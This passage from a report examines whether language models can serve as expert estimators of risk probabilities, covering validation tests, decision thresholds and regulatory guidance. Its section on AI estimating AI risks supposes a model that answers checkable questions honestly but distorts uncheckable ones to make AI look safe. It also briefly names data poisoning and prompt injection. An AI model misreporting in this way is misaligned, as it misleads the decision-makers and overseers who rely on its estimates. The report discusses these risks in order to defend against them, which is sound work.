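Potash built the questions so that he knew the true probabilities, which let him check whether incoherent answers were also inaccurate. In every model, larger gaps between answers went with larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. The gap can still help find weak estimates when nobody knows the truth. A small gap is less informative, since the models' direct answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average even when the gap was below 0.1.

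He also asked some questions in three wordings, which shows whether a gap depends on the wording. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several wordings would remove much of the problem. Gemini's tended to stay on the same side of zero, so asking again would not help.

Whether a model passes a coherence test can depend on how the analyst asks the questions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which treats coherence as a precondition for reading a model's answers as beliefs, distinguishes between asking for related probabilities in separate chats and in a single chat. The single chat is an easier test because the model can adjust each answer to fit the earlier ones.

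Rare events need a stricter measure of consistency than the usual ones. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) scores incoherence by the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, and counts a profit of 0.01 as a failure. A model that gives an event 60% and its opposite 50% barely fails. But a model that gives a disaster 0.1% and its absence 99% yields a profit of only 0.005 and passes, although the second answer implies a 1% chance of disaster, ten times the first. Potash's method would miss this too, because he treats every probability below 1% as 1%. For small probabilities, the analyst should compare log-odds without such a cut-off.

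Finally, a model's stated probabilities may be consistent with each other but not with its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tested models for both kinds of consistency, and those that did well on one did not necessarily do well on the other.

### What later outcomes can settle

Outcomes are the most convincing test, but for rare events they accumulate too slowly. To support the claim that a failure rate is below p with 95% confidence, an engineer needs enough trials without a failure that a rate of exactly p would have produced one 95% of the time. The number of trials n must satisfy

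(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which is roughly n ≥ 3/p.

| Claimed upper limit for the rate | Trials needed, all without an event |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A single event during testing raises the number of trials required from 29,956 to about 47,000. Even a system twice as safe as claimed, with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, would have only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 trials without an event. For a disaster that could happen at most once a year, 30,000 trials would take 30,000 years. A strong prior would reduce the number of trials needed, but here the analyst wants to test the prior itself.

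Breaking a risk into steps makes it easier to validate parts of the estimate. Suppose an attack has four independent steps and an attacker has a 10% chance of completing each, which gives an overall probability of 1 in 10,000. A few hundred trials are enough to measure a 10% rate reasonably well. Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of partial validation, using randomised trials that measure how much novices gain from access to an AI system. The analyst can compare the result with the risk model's estimate before adding it to the model.

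The weak point is the assumption that the steps are independent. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. If attackers who manage the first step have a 50% chance at each of the other three, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.5³, or 1.25%, which is 125 times the original figure of 0.01%. An experiment on the first step alone would give 10% in either case.

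Past incidents provide some further checks, but sources differ widely in how they report damage. Jackson and colleagues also expect it to become harder to establish how often attacks succeed without AI, as attackers use AI in ways that nobody records. They suggest concentrating on the inputs that most affect the final risk. If varying an input widely hardly changes that risk, an error in the input does little harm.

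### When AI estimates the risks of AI

Jackson and colleagues raise a difficulty in their September 2026 workshop report that none of these tests removes. A language model that estimates the risks of AI is assessing the class of system it belongs to. It may repeat what people have written about AI, and a sufficiently capable model might also answer strategically.

Kauk (2026) gives an example of apparent agreement in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. In November he asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human control over the future, a question taken from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16%, and the middle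 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

This estimate would do well on several of the tests in the first table. It is fairly stable when the models answer repeatedly, hardly depends on how long they reason, and falls between the human median and mean. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. The models have probably learned a typical published figure. He suggests testing whether models still give 10% when developers leave such estimates out of the training text.

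Agreement with experts cannot validate a model's estimate when the experts' views are in its training text. Spiro found that the models' forecasting biases closely resembled people's, and also worries about the effect on human judgment. A colleague who disagrees may make a forecaster reconsider, while an AI system that shares the forecaster's bias removes that correction and may appear objective.

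Strategic answering is harder to test for. A model with the goal of making AI look safe could answer every seed question honestly, because a false answer there would be caught, and distort only the estimates that nobody can check. Its good record would make the false estimates more credible. Human experts with a financial interest pose the same problem, but a panel can ask them to declare that interest.

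Lorenz and Fritz's proxy tasks offer a little reassurance. The panels' estimates of AI agents' ability to hack were close to the truth, even though some of the agents ran on models from the same developers as the panels. But the neighbouring scores made a large distortion easy to spot, and the answers had no consequences.

Comparing a strong model with a weaker one does not solve the problem either. In Kauk's data, the typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, and price roughly tracks capability. The difference might reflect better understanding, different training or something else. Researchers could also look for a gap between a model's stated estimate and the one its internal activations indicate. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found that, in forecasting, probabilities read from the activations were much better calibrated than the stated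 ones, but it did not test deliberate distortion.

The most practical defence is to make the checkable questions indistinguishable from the others. Hanea and Nane note that human experts can often recognise seed questions about past results, but that predictions do not stand out. An analyst can mix questions about unpublished or future results on AI systems with the target questions, using the same format and separate chats. Jackson and colleagues do not want to exclude language models from such work, but they call for several methods and human oversight.

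### A test sequence to register in advance

Analysts who choose the tests after seeing the estimates can nearly always find some that the estimates pass. Suppose an analyst tries five prompts, each on ten new seed questions, and all five produce 90% ranges that contain the true value only 75% of the time. The chance that at least one prompt gets eight or more of its ten ranges right is 98%. If each prompt is instead tested on a hundred questions and must get at least 85 right, the chance that any of them passes is about 5%.

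Zou and Liu fixed their pass marks in advance, along with their rule for selecting data sets. Their all-or-nothing rule kept average losses within the limits they had set, but it used the harmful air-quality prior, so they had to report the verdict as "PARTIAL". They had also announced that they would register with a third party, but instead they published the frozen rules with their code. An outside registry would be better because readers could verify when the rules were fixed.

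The steps below apply the same idea to an estimate made without data. No agreed standard exists, so the pass marks are proposals based on the results above.

| Step | What the analyst does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the method | Registers the model version, prompts, briefing, number of runs and pooling rule | No later changes |
| 2. Seed questions | Mixes 100 questions from at least ten unrelated sources with the target questions; the answers are unpublished, newly computed or later than the training cut-off | At least 85 of the 90% ranges contain the answer |
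| 3. Proxy task | Hides measured results one at a time, then hides the best performers together | Error at most half that of guessing the average; for the best performers, below that of guessing the highest visible result |
| 4. Evidence | Reverses one decisive fact in each of ten briefings, then adds a neutral paragraph to each | Right direction in at least nine; the neutral paragraph moves the estimate no more than a rerun does |
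| 5. Rewording | Asks the target question in three wordings | Largest answer (or its odds, for a probability) at most 1.5 times the smallest |
| 6. Coherence | Compares direct answers with answers rebuilt from their parts, in separate chats | Average gap at most 0.2 in log-odds, and at most 0.5 for the target |
| 7. Experts | Has a small human panel answer the target question independently | No mark, but a difference of more than a factor of two needs an explanation |
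| 8. Outcomes | Lists the assumptions behind the estimate and the events that would contradict them | The analyst repeats the sequence when one of these events occurs |

The marks are demanding, but at least some existing systems would pass most of the steps. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 meet the first half of the proxy mark on all three benchmarks, although Opus 4.1 barely meets it on BountyBench. Llama-4 Maverick misses it on two. Three of Potash's seven models meet the average mark for coherence. The ransom question would have failed step 5. At step 4, a model that changed its estimates in random directions would get nine or more directions right about 1% of the time.

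Step 2 is likely to be the main obstacle. No model's coverage reached 85% in the studies of 90% ranges described earlier, so the analyst would normally need to apply a conformal correction first. The correction becomes part of the frozen method, and the questions used to fit it cannot count toward the 100.

A reliable method will sometimes fail by bad luck. If it had an independent 95% chance of passing each of the five steps with numerical pass marks (2 to 6), it would pass all five only 77% of the time. The registration could therefore allow one retry on new questions if the analyst publishes both results. At step 2, a retry would raise the chance of accepting a judge with 75% coverage only from about 1% to 2%.

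## When may a high-stakes decision rest on an AI-supplied prior?

An estimate may be good enough for one decision but not for another, depending on whether a plausible error would change the choice and how serious the consequences of the wrong choice would be.

### A safeguard that pays above 0.2%

Suppose a company can buy a safeguard for $2 million that would prevent a loss of $1 billion. If the loss has probability p, going without the safeguard costs p × $1 billion on average. The two options cost the same when

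p = 2 million / 1 billion = 0.2%.

A company that wants the lowest average cost should buy the safeguard if the mean of its prior for p is above 0.2%. The mean is 0.1% under its engineers' prior and 0.4% under a language model's, so only the language model's prior favours buying.

| | If 0.1% is right | If 0.4% is right |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost with the safeguard | $2 million | $2 million |
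| Average cost without it | $1 million | $4 million |
| Average cost of the wrong choice | $1 million | $2 million |

Going without the safeguard when it is needed costs twice as much as buying it when it is not. The company should therefore buy the safeguard whenever it gives the model's figure a probability above one third, even if it thinks the engineers are more likely to be right.

The decision can also depend on the pooling rule. With equal weights, a linear pool gives 0.25%, so the company buys, while a logarithmic pool gives 0.2%, the break-even point. If the model's estimate counts the same as each of five engineers' estimates, the linear pool gives 0.15%, and the company does not buy. The pooling rule would not matter if the engineers' estimate were 0.5% and the model's 5%, because both are above the break-even point.

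The width of the prior matters too, because a wider lognormal prior with the same median has a higher mean, and the calculation uses the mean. Take a lognormal prior with a median of 0.1%. If its 90% interval runs from 0.03% to 0.3%, its mean is about 0.125%. If the interval runs from 0.01% to 1%, the mean is about 0.27%, and the safeguard is worth buying. Language models' ranges are usually too narrow, so a model's prior can make a safeguard look not worth buying even when the prior's median is right.

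### When more elicitation is worth paying for

Suppose the company considers the two figures equally likely to be right. Without further information, it buys the safeguard for $2 million. If it could find out which figure was right, it would buy only half the time, and its average cost would fall to $1.5 million. Further elicitation is therefore worth at most the $500,000 difference.

Real panels are less reliable. Suppose a second panel would pick the right figure 80% of the time. If it picked 0.4%, the company would buy as before. If it picked 0.1%, the company's mean would fall to 0.16%, and going without would cost $1.6 million on average, $400,000 less than buying. The two results are equally likely, so the panel is worth $200,000. Ten experts who each worked 40 hours at $300 an hour would cost $120,000, so the company should hire them.

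A panel that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because even if it picked 0.1%, the company's mean would be 0.22% and the company would still buy. A second language model's answer costs a few dollars, but it would also be worth nothing if that model's errors closely matched the first's, because it couldn't change the decision.

### What the rules require

Regulators have rules for expert judgment and rules for AI, but few that cover both. *Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the NICE Decision Support Unit's guidance on survival estimates, makes the company that submits a drug responsible for any elicitation. It recommends at least three experts and a report detailed enough for someone else to repeat the exercise. The company should publish the experts' names, expertise and conflicts of interest, but keep individual judgments anonymous. None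 of the 24 recommendations mentions AI, and the document is not formal NICE policy.

Companies have been slow to use structured elicitation. Oakley and colleagues reviewed 36 cancer appraisals from the year to October 2024, and only four used it. In 29 others, companies consulted clinicians less formally, typically by showing them survival curves or predictions and asking whether these looked plausible. Thurgar, Hopmans Galofre and colleagues, in *Structured Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Estimates in NICE Appraisals* (November 2026), reviewed appraisals published between March 2025 and May 2026. Long-term survival was a key issue in 47, and again only four used structured elicitation. One cited the new guidance, though some of the submissions were probably under way before it appeared. But two committees called the absence of structured elicitation a weakness, which may persuade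 companies more than the guidance has.

NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* requires companies to declare and explain any use of AI and to remain accountable for the result. It also holds that AI should add to human involvement, not replace it. NICE regards using AI to estimate how treatments compare as higher-risk, and expects sensitivity analysis and a check against other methods. The position does not mention expert elicitation, but its principles would seem to allow a language model's survival estimate alongside the clinicians' estimates. They would not seem to allow a simulated panel in place of the clinicians. NICE intends to replace the position with fuller guidance, and its 2026/27 plan, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, promises a framework for AI in evidence generation by March 2027.

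In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued separate draft guidance on priors and on AI. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) asks companies to fix a trial's prior in advance and justify it. A company that borrows outside information should list both the sources it used and those it left out, and show that it did not choose sources because they were favourable. It should report how many patients' worth of information the prior adds and how other reasonable priors would change the result. Formal expert elicitation may help to decide how much weight earlier data deserve, if the company consults the FDA first. The document's section on priors does not mention AI.

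The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its two worked examples are a system that predicts which patients will react badly to a drug and one that checks how full vials are, neither of which supplies expert judgment. The European Medicines Agency's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) sets out ten principles, including a well-defined role for the AI, traceable documentation and regular re-evaluation, but they do not cover AI as an expert either.

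Nuclear regulators have relied on expert judgment for decades. Jackson and colleagues trace the approach to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures and gave each a probability. The Commission's 1997 guidelines for judging earthquake hazards at nuclear sites, updated in 2018, call for expert workshops and a peer-review panel that follows the work throughout for the most demanding studies. EFSA's guidance on expert judgment in food safety dates from 2014. These documents are all older than the language models that researchers now use as simulated experts, so they neither permit nor forbid such use.

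An applicant using a language model as an expert would be wise to meet both sets of requirements, though they are hard to reconcile on disclosure. A company can publish a clinician's name, qualifications and conflicts of interest, but a model has none of these. The nearest equivalents are its exact version, its training data cutoff and its developer's stake in the answer.

### Who answers for the number?

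A prior is a belief, so somebody has to hold it. NICE's accountability rule makes an organisation responsible, but a named person should also adopt the prior as their own. That person must be able to explain to a committee why the figure is 0.4% and not 0.1%. If nobody can, the organisation is presenting a number that no one believes. This requirement can fail, because a busy analyst may sign off on a plausible explanation that the model wrote.

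Officials cannot question a model as they would an expert, and they may also worry that the party that ran it stands to gain from the answer. Defenders of simulated panels can reply that expert meetings are hard to audit too, and Oakley and colleagues' review supports them. The public documents for the four appraisals with structured elicitation never explicitly mentioned a facilitator. For three, the documents did not fully describe how the company combined the experts' judgments, and for two it was unclear whether the experts could confer before giving their numbers. A simulated panel can leave a complete record of its briefing, prompts, answers and summaries, and an auditor can rerun it.

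This is an advantage, but a rerun shows only that the number came from the stated procedure. The written reasons may not be what moved the estimate, and the file is useful only if it contains every run. Suppose reruns of the model in the safeguard example typically differ from 0.4% by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The lowest of 20 runs would then be about 0.19%, just below break-even. A company that didn't want to buy the safeguard could submit only that run, with a complete and honest-looking record. The regulator could prevent this by running the panel itself from the submitted briefing, at very little cost.

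Part of the advantage comes from ordinary record-keeping, which human panels could adopt. If companies followed the reporting advice in *Technical Support Document 26*, a reader could reconstruct a meeting fairly well.

### Confidentiality, versions and tampering

A dossier on a new cancer drug may contain unpublished trial data, and a briefing on a cyberattack may describe the weaknesses of a real network. Sending either to a commercial AI service discloses it to another company, and the contract has to specify what that company may keep. An organisation can avoid this disclosure by running a downloadable model on its own servers. Doing so need not reduce accuracy, since two of the downloadable models in Lorenz and Fritz's tests were about as accurate as the commercial ones.

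Running the AI model in-house also keeps it from changing mid-project. Vendors update and retire commercial models, and a risk model with hundreds of inputs may take months to fill in, so an update could mean that half the inputs come from a different "expert". The newer version isn't always more accurate. In a test for NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025), an AI tool rebuilt a published model of whether a treatment is worth its cost. The totals for costs and health gains differed from the original by 23% when the tool used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and by 37% when it used the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-4o could not complete the task. The conclusion about cost-effectiveness stayed the same, and the developers attributed most of the gap to different modelling assumptions rather than coding errors.

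If the model version changes, the analyst should repeat the whole elicitation, including the seed questions, and report both sets of results. Good scores for the old version are weak evidence of how well the new one will perform. The analyst should also save each model's raw answers, because a retired model cannot be rerun.

People can tamper with the evidence an AI system relies on. NICE asks companies to guard against data poisoning, in which someone alters the data the system uses, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material it reads. For a risk such as terrorism or cybercrime, the people being assessed might plant the material. An analyst can reduce the danger by giving the model a fixed set of checked documents instead of open web access.

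Selective evidence is a simpler and probably more common form of manipulation. A company that writes the briefing can shift the estimate by leaving out an unfavourable study, without altering the model. An outside specialist should therefore check a simulated panel's briefing for gaps, as human experts would check a dossier. In a dispute, each side could write its own briefing, and the analyst could run the same panel on both. If the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, the disagreement is about the evidence, and the committee can examine the studies that appear in only one briefing.

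### Four uses and what an error would cost

The FDA's draft guidance on AI rates the risk of a use by combining influence, the weight of the AI's output relative to other evidence, with consequence, the harm a wrong decision would do. If an AI system alone decides which patients can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect, both are high, and so is the risk. An AI system that checks the volume of every vial also affects patients' safety, but if staff independently measure a sample from each batch, its influence is low, and the FDA rates the risk as medium. Influence and consequence also distinguish four ways of using an AI-supplied prior.

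| Use | Influence | Costliest error | Condition for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening many parameters | Low | Dropping a parameter that drives the risk | People estimate every parameter that could change the decision |
| Comparison answer beside a human panel | Low | The panel treats agreement as confirmation | Experts answer first, and the AI's figures stay out of the pool |
| Input to a risk model | Medium | Several inputs are wrong in the same direction | The analyst varies all the AI's inputs together |
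| Sole basis for a safety threshold | High | An unsafe system passes | The AI's figure may only make the threshold stricter |

**Screening.** A risk model may have 200 parameters when a human panel only has time to estimate 20. A language model can give rough values for all of them, and the analyst can find which ones most affect the total. The values don't need to be very precise for this. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can disagree widely on the expected damage and still rank the available precautions in the same order. They suggest that directional estimates may be enough for setting priorities.

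The screen may drop an important parameter that nobody looks at again. Checking a random sample gives limited protection. If experts examine 20 of the 180 dropped parameters and find that none matters, as many as 23 of the 180 could still be important, at 95% confidence. It is safer to drop a parameter only if the decision stays the same across a range far wider than the one elicited from the model.

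Comparing a model's answer with the panel's, as Gosling proposed, can reveal a misread question or a forgotten factor. In the safeguard example, the gap between 0.1% and 0.4% would be a reason for the company to consider paying for more elicitation. When the two answers agree, experts may become less careful, even though both answers could rest on the same mistaken belief. A sensible rule is to do more work when the answers disagree, but never to skip planned work because they agree.

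Suppose the engineers' risk model gets its 0.1% by multiplying a 2% chance that an attacker gets in by a 5% chance that a break-in causes the billion-dollar loss. The 2% comes from a language model, and the break-even value for that input is 4%. If the language model's range, widened after testing it on questions with known answers, reaches only 3%, the decision does not depend on the 2% being exactly right. If the range reaches 10%, people should estimate that input instead.

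This works for one input but can mislead when there are several. Suppose an analyst multiplies five AI-supplied probabilities, each too low by a factor of 1.5. Correcting only one raises the product from 0.1% to 0.15%, and the company still goes without the safeguard. Correcting all five raises it to 0.76%, nearly four times the break-even value. When one model supplies every input, the errors are likely to be in the same direction, so the analyst should vary the inputs together.

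There is a case for basing a threshold solely on an AI-supplied prior. Most human experts also fail Cooke's calibration test, suitable specialists may not exist, and a decision may be due before anyone can assemble a panel. Decision-makers who reject a model's estimate still need a number, and the default they use instead may be worse.

The case against is stronger at present. Jackson and colleagues note that thresholds may need conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, and language models are weakest at the upper end of their ranges. Many risk models also cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their totals may be lower bounds. When the threshold governs AI systems, relying on an AI-supplied prior is also circular. And a developer who knows which model will set the limit has a reason to learn which briefings produce a generous limit.

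A company could still let an AI-supplied prior make a threshold stricter. In the safeguard example, an unnecessary safeguard would waste at most $2 million, while wrongly skipping one could expose the company to the billion-dollar loss. But a company that applied this rule to 100 risks could spend $200 million on safeguards, many of them unnecessary, so people would need to review the expensive cases.

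Sometimes no human or machine understands a risk well enough to give a meaningful prior. For severe uncertainty, Kutej and Rass mention approaches such as robust decision making, which looks for options that do tolerably well across many possible futures. A simple version works for the safeguard. Buying it can waste at most $2 million, while going without it wastes more than that, on average, if p is above 0.4%. A company that wants to limit its largest possible regret therefore needs to judge only whether p could plausibly exceed 0.4%, and doesn't need to trust anyone's mean for p.

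### What a report should disclose

*The ELEVATE-AI LLMs Framework* (2025), from an ISPOR working group, is a framework for evaluating language models in health economics. For a prior in particular, the guidance on expert judgment, AI and Bayesian trials suggests that a report should include:

- the name of the person who adopts the prior, with their expertise and conflicts of interest, and any stake the model's developer has in the answer
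- the model's version and settings, the dates of the runs, and whether an auditor can still run it
- the full briefing and prompts, and the sources that the analyst left out, with reasons
- every run, including discarded ones, and the individual answers as well as the pooled one
- the ranges before and after any correction, and the results of validation tests registered in advance
- the number of observations the prior is worth, and the result with a vague prior and with a human panel's prior
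- the break-even value at which the decision would change.

If the briefing is confidential, the regulator can receive the full version and the public can receive a summary. The last item belongs on the first page because it lets a reader judge the others. For the safeguard, it might read: "We would go without the safeguard if the risk were below 0.2%. Five engineers gave 0.1% and a language model gave 0.4%. We bought it because the model pointed out a possible failure that the engineers had not considered and could not rule out."
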